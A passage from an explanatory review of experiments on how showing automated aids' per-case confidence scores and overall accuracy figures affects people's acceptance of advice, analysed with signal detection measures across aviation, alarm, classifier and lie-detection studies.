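
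### From one experiment to a design recommendation

McGuirl and Sarter suggested that their findings could guide the design of decision aids in other "event-driven high-tempo domains". Goddard and colleagues used the finding in their review of automation bias, which drew on research from many fields but focused on health care. They recommended showing users an updated confidence level with the aid's output.

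The evidence behind that advice was much narrower than the review as a whole. Most of the studies in Goddard's table of extracted papers cover other topics, such as training, the aid's reliability or whether two people make fewer errors than one. Many compare doctors' diagnoses with and without computer assistance. The direct evidence for updated confidence came largely from McGuirl and Sarter's 30 pilots, who used a trend display in an emergency that gave them immediate feedback. A doctor may not learn for weeks whether a drug was the right choice, and so can't correct a first response as those pilots did.

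## How acceptance shifts when confidence varies from case to case

The pilots in the icing simulator followed the aid's advice more often when its confidence was high, and students doing quite different tasks did the same. This doesn't show that any of them became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

### From a score to a decision

According to theories of supervisory monitoring, which deal with how people divide their attention among automated processes, people seek out information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Tatasciore and colleagues used this idea to predict how a confidence score affects decisions. If the score is high, an error is unlikely, so checking the underlying information will rarely change the decision, and the user may only glance at it. If the score is low, checking is more useful, so the user should look longer and set a higher standard for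 how convincing the advice must look before accepting it.

If a low confidence score only makes users harder to convince, they will accept less of both the wrong and the correct advice, so their response bias (c) will rise and their sensitivity (d′) will stay the same. If a low score makes them check more carefully, and the checking works, they will reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, so d′ will rise on the low-confidence cases.

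Scores can also help people who are no better at checking the advice than before. Most wrong advice falls among the low-confidence cases, so a user who is harder to convince there and easier to convince elsewhere will reject more wrong advice for each correct recommendation they also reject. Their d′ over all cases rises, even if it doesn't rise at any single score level. An experiment therefore has to compare people who see scores with people who don't, as well as comparing high-scoring cases with low-scoring ones.

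### Two hundred missions with and without confidence labels

Tatasciore and colleagues made both comparisons with 131 students, who each planned 200 missions. For each mission, the student compared two uncrewed vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Each factor had its own weight, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. The aid recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The student then learned whether the aid's recommendation and their own decision were right.

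The researchers randomly assigned 67 students to see the aid's two confidence labels and 64 to see the advice alone. Both groups' training described the aid only as "reasonably reliable", so students without labels had to work out its 75% accuracy from feedback. The experiment therefore did not compare confidence labels for each case with a precise overall rating.

The labels didn't significantly change the average on any measure. Students who saw them accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, with a d′ of 1.98. The other students accepted 88% and rejected 73%, with a d′ of 1.99. Decision times, workload, trust and ratings of the aid's usability didn't differ significantly either.

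The students hadn't ignored the labels, though. Within the group that saw them, behaviour changed from mission to mission:

| | "Somewhat confident" (60%) | "Highly confident" (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.47 | 4.18 |

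Low confidence made the students less ready to agree, so they rejected a larger share of the correct recommendations (under-acceptance) and accepted a smaller share of the wrong ones (over-acceptance). Their ability to tell correct from wrong recommendations, measured by d′, did not differ significantly between confidence levels. They still accepted more wrong recommendations in total at low confidence, because the aid was wrong more often then. In 100 missions, an average student accepted about five wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" and two marked "highly confident".

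If students had used the extra 1.7 seconds on low-confidence missions to check more carefully, d′ should have risen, but it did not. The times may also be misleading, because Tatasciore and colleagues timed only correct decisions. About a third of the correct decisions on low-confidence missions were rejections, compared with one in fourteen on high-confidence missions. If rejecting advice takes longer than accepting it, some of the delay came from the larger share of rejections rather than from more careful checking.

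A second part of the experiment tested the checking explanation more directly. In one block of 100 missions, the aid showed only how much weight it gave each factor. In the other, it also showed its calculations, so a student could notice that it had overlooked rain on the route. To stop students from rejecting advice as soon as they saw any mistake, the researchers added harmless mistakes to 10% of the correct recommendations.

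Seeing the aid's reasons in the fuller display helped students tell correct advice from wrong advice, raising d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 across both groups. Showing the aid's confidence didn't lead them to make better use of those reasons. If low confidence had sent students to study the calculations, the display should have helped them most on the low-confidence missions. It raised d′ by 0.23 on those missions and by 0.41 on the high-confidence ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

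### How far the students should have shifted

Becoming readier to agree when confidence is high is the right response to an accurate score, even though it means accepting more of the wrong advice at that level. The students may still have shifted by the wrong amount. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives a formula for the best threshold in a signal detection task, assuming that both kinds of error are equally costly. If p is the probability that the advice is correct, the formula becomes

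best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For low-confidence missions, p is 0.60 and d′ is 1.87, so the best c is −0.22. The students' average was very close, at −0.23. For high-confidence missions, p is 0.90 and d′ is 1.80, so the best c is −1.22, but their average was only −0.53. With the best threshold, they would have accepted 98% of the correct high-confidence advice and 63% of the wrong high-confidence advice. The students got about 44 of every 50 high-confidence missions right. They would have got 45 right by accepting every recommendation and 46 by using the best threshold.

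On these estimates, the students were too reluctant to accept high-confidence advice, even though they accepted more than a third of the wrong recommendations at that level. A designer who saw only how often they accepted wrong recommendations might try to make them more sceptical, which would lower their accuracy.

Even perfect use of the labels would have helped only a little. A student with a d′ of 1.85 on every mission who used the best single threshold would get about 86 of 100 missions right. Using the best threshold for each label, the same student would get about 88 right, and d′ over all missions would rise to roughly 2.03. The margin of error on the difference in d′ between the two groups was about 0.3, so the experiment could easily have missed this gain of roughly 0.18.

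The labels could add so little because the students were already good at the task. In 20 practice missions without the aid, they were right about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the aid. The researchers had also assigned the labels regardless of each mission's difficulty, so a student's own skill should have been about the same at both confidence levels. Like Dana in the earlier example, these students could gain by relying on the aid only when its confidence was high, but the gain would be small.

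### False alarms in radar images

In Spain and Bliss's 2009 study, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students looked for an enemy target in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second. An automated aid then showed its confidence that a target was present, as 75%, 50% or 25%, and the student decided whether there had been one. The students completed two sessions, one with clear images and one with poor images. Each session included 24 images at each confidence level and 24 without the aid.

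Because the image had gone before the score appeared, the score couldn't affect how carefully anyone looked at it. It could change only how ready they were to report a target. In the table for clear images, the share of targets found is an estimate from the published averages:

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target | Times students reported a target | Targets found | False alarms on empty images |
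|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 of 24 | 18.4 | 81% | 63% |
| 50% | 12 of 24 | 12.5 | 64% | 40% |
| 25% | 6 of 24 | 8.2 | 59% | 26% |

Without the aid, students gave false alarms on 36% of empty images. Spain and Bliss treated the higher rate at 75% confidence as a drawback of showing confidence, and compared it to automation bias. But the scores were accurate, since 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target. A student who reported a target every time would have been right on 18 of those 24 images, with false alarms on all six empty ones. The students were right on about 17. At 25% confidence, a student who never reported a target would have been right 18 times, and the students were again right about 17 times.

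If a missed target and a false alarm are equally bad, the students raised too few false alarms at 75% confidence. Their d′ on those images was only about 0.55, so they had little information of their own, and their best threshold would have produced false alarms on about 96% of the empty images. A soldier who might fire on an empty building would need a much stricter threshold, but Spain and Bliss didn't say that either error should count for more.

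The scores also didn't increase false alarms overall. Across all three confidence levels, students gave false alarms on about 37% of the clear, empty images, almost the same as without the aid. They gave more false alarms when the score indicated that a target was likely and fewer when it indicated that one was unlikely, as they should if the score is accurate. With poor images, the rates were 81% when a target was rated likely, 58% at the middle level and 41% when it was rated unlikely, compared with 57% without the aid.

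Spain and Bliss also varied the aid's reputation, telling some students that it was a highly advanced detector with superior test scores and others that it was an obsolete one with inferior scores. These descriptions worked like overall ratings, but false ones, because a confidence score of 75% was equally accurate under either description. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor images and 75% confidence, students reported a target 20.3 times out of 24 with the "expert" aid and 17.8 times with the "novice" one. At 50% confidence, the figures were 15.7 and 12.8, and at 25% the description made no significant difference.

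A claim about the whole system can therefore change how people respond to the score on a single case, at least when they have little evidence of their own. In this experiment, the flattering description may even have helped at 75% confidence. Students could barely distinguish targets in the poor images, so their best policy was to report a target every time, and the description led them to report targets more often. An equally flattering description would do harm if the aid's scores were inflated.

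### Graded certainty about coloured dots

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) came closer to comparing an overall rating alone with an overall rating plus case confidence. Participants judged whether images made of blue and orange dots, split 52% to 48%, were mostly blue or mostly orange. Without help, they were right about 84% of the time. Everyone learned that the aid was correct 93% of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a rating with each judgement, such as "Orange 2.14", where a higher number meant the judgement was more likely to be right. In the second, it gave only the colour.

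The ratings made no detectable difference to how much the aid helped. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without. In the experiment with the 0.58 gain, participants also earned points for correct answers and lost points for errors, which made no clear difference either. Participants were about 90% accurate in all three experiments, but would have reached 93% by ignoring the images and copying the aid.

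The ratings did contain useful information. Bartlett and McCarley generated them from two normal curves whose averages were three standard deviations apart, so the aid's chance of being right at a rating of r was

1 / (1 + e^(−3r))

This gives 82% at a rating of 0.5, 95% at 1 and 99.8% at 2.14. About 14% of ratings fell below 0.5, and the aid was right on only 68% of those images. A participant who judged those images themselves and followed the aid on the rest would have been right about 95.5% of the time.

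The formula also shows why the ratings were hard to use. A rating of 1 was already close to certainty, but the participants knew only that a higher rating was better. The unfamiliar scale can't be the whole reason they gained nothing, though. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) replaced the raw ratings with odds, confidence ratings or words in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and performance was similar in every format.

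Participants relied too little on even the aid's plain colour judgements. They shifted their response threshold (c) toward the colour the aid named, but only about half as far as they should have. The average c was −0.54 after one answer and +0.60 after the other, while the best values were about −1.19 and +1.19. Bartlett and McCarley connect this with "sluggish beta", a known tendency for people to adjust their threshold too little when the frequency or consequences of an event change. The vehicle students' response to high-confidence advice fits this pattern.

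The problem also appears when researchers compare whole aids of different quality. *Leaving money on the table* reports a later experiment with 127 people, in which performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. Participants didn't increase their reliance enough when the aid improved or when they needed it more. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and found that people came closest to the best possible performance with the less reliable aids. She explains that as an aid becomes less useful, the best strategy comes closer to ignoring it.

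This may be why the vehicle students seemed well calibrated on low-confidence missions. At 60%, the best threshold is close to neutral, so people who adjust too little still end up near it. Their success at that level therefore isn't good evidence that they understood what "somewhat confident" meant.

People can combine graded opinions, however. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people working with an aid that gave its certainty on each trial. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the aid's ratings to save effort. Compared with the best possible use of the colour judgements alone, perfect use of the ratings would have raised accuracy only from about 95% to 96.5%. A participant could reasonably decide that this improvement was not worth learning an unfamiliar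 scale, though they would have gained more by simply agreeing with the aid.

### Graded alarms and the cry-wolf problem

Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, add levels such as a yellow warning to an alarm that would otherwise be only on or off. Bartlett and McCarley report that Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found better performance with a four-level alarm than with a two-level one. Designers often make alarms very sensitive so that they miss few dangers, but the many false alarms that result lead operators to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

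*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that when people had to respond to alerts while doing another task, a likelihood alarm increased their trust and improved their performance on both tasks. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) reports that participants in that experiment responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms, which were right 43% of the time. With the likelihood alarm, they responded to 99% of the red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and to 31% of the yellow warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

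Wiczorek and colleagues then compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 master's students had to calculate orders for chemicals while an automated system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. When it raised an alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with nothing to go on except the alert. After a practice round with feedback, the researchers told each student how often every type of alert was right. Students with the ordinary alarm therefore had an accurate overall rating, and the others had an accurate figure for each level:

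| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Real problems | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| One warning level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with one warning level than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with two. Going by the response rates, they made about 35 errors in 68 alerts with the ordinary alarm, 22 with one warning level and 18 with two. They improved because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't change significantly, and Wiczorek and colleagues point out that misses are the more dangerous errors.

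With the ordinary alarm, the students would have made only about 29 errors if they had ignored every alert. They responded to more than half, although they could not tell which were real. The levels gave them a reason to act on some alerts and ignore others. They acted on almost every red alarm and, in the system that also had amber warnings, ignored almost every yellow one.

The second warning level may have helped simply because students treated yellow much like green, as Wiczorek and colleagues suggest, so the four-state system worked for them like an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. An ordinary alarm that sounded only for cases marked red or amber would give 34 alerts, 68% of them real. Students who acted on every alert would make about 17 errors, slightly fewer than they made with two warning levels. The designers could then have achieved most of the benefit by changing the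 threshold, provided that people trusted the stricter alarm enough to act on every alert.

### Why only some experiments found gains

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a second task may explain why the alarm studies found a benefit and theirs didn't. People who have little time to check advice may depend more on a quick signal of its quality. The vehicle and dot experiments had no second task, which fits this explanation. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a second task and still found no advantage for three alert levels over two. Bartlett and McCarley also list the chemical-plant experiment among those that failed to find a benefit. The students in that experiment did make fewer wrong responses to alerts, but they did no better on their orders.

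How often low scores occur is a less convincing explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues note that their two labels were equally common, so students' extra caution on half of the missions roughly balanced their extra readiness to agree on the other half. This can explain why the overall acceptance rate didn't change, but not why d′ over all missions stayed the same, because an adjustment in the right direction should raise d′ even when acceptance balances out. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey also found no effect on performance when they changed the proportions of different alert types in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*.

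Access to raw data makes more difference, but not always in the same direction. The chemical-plant students couldn't inspect the containers, so they had only the alert level to go on. The vehicle students could work out the right answer from the screen, so a score could add much less. Yet Wiczorek and Manzey found that people performed best when they had both a likelihood alarm and a way to check alerts against raw data. Being able to check improved decisions about alerts with both the likelihood alarm and the ordinary alarm, but it hurt performance on the other task only with the ordinary alarm.

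A likely reason is that the levels helped people decide which alerts to check, leaving more time for the other task. The vehicle students also spent less time on high-confidence missions and more on low-confidence ones, but they had no other task to spend the saved time on. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage for likelihood alarms when checking became more demanding. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which scores no longer help people decide what to check once checking is too demanding.

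The distance between the score levels seems to matter most. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the pilots had much more to gain than the vehicle students from rejecting low-confidence advice. The chemical-plant students also had good reason to treat the levels differently. With no other information about a container, they should have changed their decision at 50%, and the red alarms were well above that point and the yellow warnings well below it.

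Estimates of the best possible accuracy in four experiments bear this out. They assume that both kinds of error are equally harmful, and the pilots' row also assumes two possible responses and no evidence apart from the aid:

| Experiment | Best accuracy without scores | Best accuracy with scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter, first responses | 71% | 79% | Fewer stalls |
| Wiczorek and colleagues, decisions about alerts | 57% | 75% | Fewer wrong decisions |
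| Tatasciore and colleagues, missions | 86% | 88% | No gain |
| Bartlett and McCarley (2017), dot images | 95% | 96.5% | No gain |

Gains appeared where the scores could have added 8 or 18 percentage points, but not where they could have added two or less. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there were only four experiments and they also differed in their tasks, displays and participants. The reduction in stalls in the first row may have come mostly from pilots correcting themselves later. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only the gap between the score levels. If that gap is the main reason the results differed, students planning the same missions should benefit from labels that mean 95% and 30%, even without a second task.

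## Accuracy figures and confidence scores in machine-learning advice

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers set the confidence levels themselves. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones, for example into loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. It calculates its own confidence scores, but its developers get an overall accuracy figure by testing it on cases it hasn't seen before. Since 2019, researchers have tested confidence scores and accuracy figures, separately and together, mostly on students and people recruited online.

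### An overall accuracy figure on its own

In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested whether a classifier's accuracy affects how much ordinary people trust it. They looked at its stated accuracy, which is the developers' figure from test data, and its observed accuracy, which is how often it is right while the person is using it. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports that both had significant effects on trust. Nizri and colleagues describe another 2019 study, by Yu and colleagues, in which people's trust grew as they used a system that was right at least 70% of the time and fell as they used a less accurate one.

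Showing a system's overall accuracy tends to change how readily people accept its advice in general. Zhang and colleagues point out this pattern in an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time. People working alone were right 51% of the time. Participants who saw the classifier's accuracy accepted more of its advice, whether correct or wrong, which is a change in response bias (c). Their own accuracy still improved, because people who barely beat chance benefit from almost anything that makes them agree more with a much more accurate classifier.

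Even an accurate overall figure can be too high for the cases where the user has a decision to make, which are the ones where the user and the aid disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the user's errors are independent of the aid's. If A is the aid's accuracy and U is the user's, then

aid's accuracy when they disagree = A(1 − U) / [A(1 − U) + U(1 − A)]

Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time and a user 65% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the aid is right 62% of the time, so the user's best policy is still to accept its answer in every disagreement. But a user who remembers mainly the disagreements will find the aid wrong more often than "75%" suggests, and may conclude that the developers exaggerated.

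The comparison with an overall figure can be misleading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Without help, the students were right 37.0% of the time. They could then change their answers after seeing an AI's answer and a notice that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their accuracy rose to only 49.8%.

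The 76% accuracy figure in the notice was a poor guide to the puzzles the students faced, so they may have wasted less good advice than it appears. Cohen and colleagues meant it as a rough summary of two models. DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle, had scored 87.9% on test data, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%). Each student saw DCNet's answers in one half of the experiment and Claude's in the other, so the figure was wrong in both halves.

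Each half ended once the student and the AI had disagreed four times, and the paper's detailed analyses cover 206 trials on which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. The paper's percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of these trials (52%). After seeing the AI's answer, the students were right on 103 (50%). Accepting the AI's answer every time would have gained them only two percentage points, so to do much better they would have had to tell which of its answers were wrong.

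The students could still go by their own confidence. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had rated their confidence in their first answer at 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when they had rated it at 5. Since every student saw the 76% figure, the experiment can't show whether seeing it made them more or less willing to switch.

### A score beside each prediction

Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a confidence score for each case would help people choose when to switch. They recruited 72 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers also listed how many people in 10 with each attribute earned that much, to give workers some of the knowledge an expert would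 have. Workers gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

After 20 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer, saw any information their group received about the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. Half of them saw a score, phrased as the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people. Half saw the model's answer, while the rest had to decide whether to use it without seeing it. The researchers also gave half of the workers a model that had no data on marital status, and told those workers so.

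After practice, all the workers learned how accurate they and the model had been on the last ten cases. The experiment therefore compared a rough overall rating with the same rating plus a confidence score for each case, which makes it one of the more direct tests of what the case scores add.

Zhang and colleagues drew the same number of cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. This made low scores much more common than they would be in ordinary use and lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75%. This sampling also made the scores informative. If accuracy in each band matched the band's midpoint, the scores' resolution would be 0.020, close to the 0.0225 of the two labels in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment.

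The workers clearly used the scores. Without scores, they switched to the model's answer about equally often in every confidence band. When shown the scores, they switched much more often if the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often if it was below 60%. The pattern was similar whether or not they could see the model's answer, so a high score led people to hand over a decision even without seeing that answer. In a follow-up with nine more workers, a chart of how each fact had influenced the model's answer had no such effect.

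None of this made the workers' final answers more accurate. On their own they were right 65% of the time, and the model was more accurate than they were in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller at low confidence. Like Emil in the earlier example, they had no score at which they should overrule the model. The accuracy figures for the bands show that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the workers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain why accuracy didn't improve, but they didn't test the idea by comparing tasks with more and less overlap.

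Shared difficulty also limits the effect of high confidence scores. When the model was most confident, the workers had usually given the same answer already, so their greater willingness to switch affected few cases. The model was right ten percentage points more often than the workers, so a worker who switched in every disagreement would gain ten points over one who never switched. If the scores had simply made workers switch in an extra 10% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by about one point.

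Leaving marital status out of the model was meant to give people information the model lacked, but it made no significant difference to how often they switched. This isn't surprising, because marital status added little to the model's accuracy (84% on test data with it, 83% without) and so gave people little basis for correcting the model.

### A larger experiment that found a gain

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found the opposite with 445 people recruited online. Each person judged 40 cases from one of three datasets: the same census data, German credit applications, or records of students who might pass or fail. One group had no help, another saw a classifier's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a graphic of its probability. After each case, all participants learned whether they had been right.

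The prediction alone raised accuracy substantially (t(436) = 9.91), and adding the probability raised it further (t(436) = 2.36, p = 0.049). Because the groups were almost the same size, the ratio of the two t-values shows that the probabilities added about a quarter as much accuracy as the predictions had. The gain from adding the probabilities was about 0.27 standard deviations. This estimate is uncertain, since a p-value of 0.049 is compatible with anything from almost no gain to one twice as large.

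| | Zhang and colleagues | Marusich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 72 | 298 |
| Cases | Income | Income, credit or school results |
| Aid's accuracy on the cases used | 75% | 88%, 76% and 82% |
| User's first answer | Before the advice | None |
| Form of the score | Times right out of 10 | Graphic of a probability |
| Effect of the scores on accuracy | None detected | Gain of about 0.27 standard deviations |

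The simplest explanation for the different results is the number of participants. With 36 workers in each group, Zhang and colleagues had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a gain as large as the one Marusich and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence against a large improvement on their task, but weak evidence for or against a small one.

The procedures may also have made a difference. Zhang and colleagues' workers gave an answer before they saw any advice. In the other experiment, participants saw the prediction and its probability from the start and gave only one answer, so the probability could influence how they looked at the case as well as how they settled a disagreement. But they didn't take significantly longer when they saw probabilities, so they can't have gained by spending much more time on each case.

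Marusich and colleagues' participants had the same information as the classifier, which was usually more accurate than they were. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw predictions alone did better than the predictions, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw probabilities. This difference could be due to chance, but most people in both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. High probabilities may therefore have helped mainly by persuading people to accept correct predictions that they would otherwise have rejected. A convincing overall rating might provide some of the same benefit.

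It is harder to say how good the scores were. Marusich and colleagues ran the classifier on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and used the resulting probabilities. They calculated a Brier score for each case from its known answer, and found that low Brier scores went with correct predictions and high ones with wrong predictions. This is almost bound to happen in a two-answer task, because a case's Brier score exceeds 0.25 whenever the classifier gives the true answer a probability below 50%, which is also when its prediction is wrong. The check therefore doesn't show how well the displayed probabilities separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues say their method is for experiments, not for real systems, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

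### Scores that people could have used better

The experiments of 2020 and 2023 used fairly simple models of tabular data. Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper includes two newer tests of adding probabilities to a prediction. In one, 100 students each solved ten hard visual puzzles, and in the other, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers picked items so that the AI was right on six out of ten, which means the results don't depend on how capable the models were.

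On the puzzles, students with no help got 24.6% right, while the four groups who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Students who also saw DCNet's probability for each of the eight options scored highest, but the four groups did not differ significantly from one another. With 20 students in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. On the law questions, students who saw ChatGPT-5's answers with its stated probabilities got 47.0% right, against 48.5% for those who saw the answers alone. Both groups would have got 60% right by copying the AI.

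The puzzle experiment also gives another reason, besides shared difficulty, for the lack of a clear gain. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule on the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities. The rule used the AI's answer if the AI's first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

| | AI's correct answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected | Right answers overall |
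|---|---|---|---|
| Students with probabilities | 91 of 120 | 30 of 80 | 121 of 200 (60.5%) |
| Simple rule | 114 of 120 | 25 of 80 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) |

The students didn't fully use the useful information in the probabilities. They corrected a few more of the AI's errors than the rule did, but rejected many more of its correct answers. The students planning missions had also accepted too little high-confidence advice. So Zhang and colleagues' explanation may be right for their task without being the general reason that scores fail to improve accuracy.

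The rule's advantage is only a rough indication of what students could have gained. It comes from ten puzzles, so one or two unusual ones could change it a lot. The researchers did fix the ten-point threshold before looking at how students had performed, so they couldn't choose the one that happened to work best. The rule also used answers from students who had already seen the AI's suggestion. Students might answer the remaining cases differently if an interface took over the confident ones.

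### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence together

A user may see an accuracy figure in the manual, a confidence score on the screen and the system's actual successes and failures. Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people weigh the three. Mechanical Turk workers read profiles of people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and confidence score, gave a final answer and then stated how likely the model's prediction was to be correct.

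There were eight groups. The model had a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%, its confidence scores were either low or high, and its observed accuracy over the first 20 cases was either 55% or 95%. The workers then judged 20 more cases, now knowing how the model had performed. Rechkemmer and Yin give these effect sizes for the second 20:

| What differed between groups | Belief that predictions were correct | Switching to the model's answer | Reported trust |
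|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores, high or low | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be correct, but barely affected what they did or how much they said they trusted the model. Observed accuracy had a large effect on both. Stated accuracy had small effects, and its effect on reported trust seems to have faded with experience. Before the workers knew how the model had performed, its effect on reported trust was 0.37 among those whose model turned out to be 55% accurate and 0.21 among those whose turned out to be 95% accurate. Afterwards it was 0.10.

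This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that workers switched much more often at high scores. The designs explain a good part of the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each worker saw the full range of scores and could compare a case marked 9 out of 10 with one marked 6 out of 10. Rechkemmer and Yin varied the level of confidence between groups, so workers with a confident model saw few unconfident predictions for comparison. Scores that are always high are closer to a second overall rating than to case confidence. The experiment shows that such a rating does little when people have better evidence about the system, but not that people ignore differences between cases.

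The way the question was asked may also explain part of the effect on belief. Workers had to state a number between 0 and 1 shortly after seeing the model's confidence on the same scale, so they could have repeated a number close to it.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have relied too much on observed accuracy, given how few cases it came from. That criticism is too harsh for the groups where the figures conflicted. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get at least 19 of 20 cases right in about one of every 2,000 sets of 20. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer right even more rarely. Unless those 20 cases were unusual, workers had good reason to believe their own experience over the stated figure. But 20 cases would be weak evidence of whether a model's accuracy is 75% or 85%, which is closer to what users usually have to decide.

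The effect of stated accuracy on switching and reported trust also depended on the accuracy workers had observed. Observed accuracy did not change how much the confidence scores affected switching, so there was no sign that workers took the scores more seriously once the model had proved reliable.

Users who see both a system's overall accuracy and its confidence in each recommendation could in principle check one against the other, because calibrated confidence scores average out to the overall accuracy. If a model has a stated accuracy of 60% but shows high confidence in nearly every case, either the accuracy figure or the scores must be wrong. An overall rating can therefore protect users from inflated scores if they notice the mismatch.

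### Confident accusations of lying

The check would have failed in a more recent experiment that combined the two kinds of information. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read ten short accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as an operation or a car accident. A fictitious lie detector gave a verdict on each. Some participants learned that it was 54% accurate and the others that it was 89%, and the verdicts each group saw were right about that often.

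Each verdict appeared on a scale from −50 (high confidence that the statement was a lie) to +50 (high confidence that it was true). Participants gave their own judgements on the same scale. Loconte and colleagues assigned five levels of confidence at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Read as probabilities, the scores averaged about 75% for both systems, which matched neither system's overall rating. Participants would have done best to ignore the scores and rely on the overall rating.

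Participants' judgements were closer to the system's when its overall accuracy rating was 89%, both when it called a statement a lie (17.0 points away on average, against 21.8) and when it called one true (2.7 points, against 7.8). Their judgements were further from the system's verdict the more confident it was, particularly when it called a statement a lie. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as a rejection of confident accusations. They connect it with truth-default theory, according to which people assume that others are honest unless they have a clear reason for suspicion, and with the negative social consequences of calling someone a liar.

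People may well be reluctant to accuse someone of lying, but distance on a scale is a poor measure of whether they reject the system's verdict. If the system shows −45 and a participant answers −25, they agree that the statement is a lie, although they are 20 points apart. If the system shows −5 and the participant answers +5, they disagree, although they are only 10 points apart. Someone who tends to rate statements as true and gives the system's rating partial weight will end up further from its verdict as its accusations become more confident, even while becoming more suspicious of the statement. A better test would be to count how many participants ended up on the same side of the midpoint as the system at each level of confidence.

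Participants lost much of the accurate system's advantage. Loconte and colleagues used the area under the curve to measure how well judgements separated lies from truths. This statistic is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The 89% accurate system scored 0.90, but people using it scored only 0.76. With the 54% accurate system, people scored 0.57 and the system 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Moving every judgement toward the middle in the same proportion would not change this statistic, so participants must also have changed how statements ranked against each other. People who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies tended to depart further from its judgements.

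Loconte and colleagues found that the effect of confidence on accusations also depended on the overall rating. With the 54% system, people's judgements moved further from its accusations as its confidence rose across most of the range, while with the 89% system this happened only at the higher levels. This combined effect was small, and it was no longer significant when the researchers put back 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. Every participant saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether the overall rating alone would have led to better judgements.

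### Confidence from aids of different reliability

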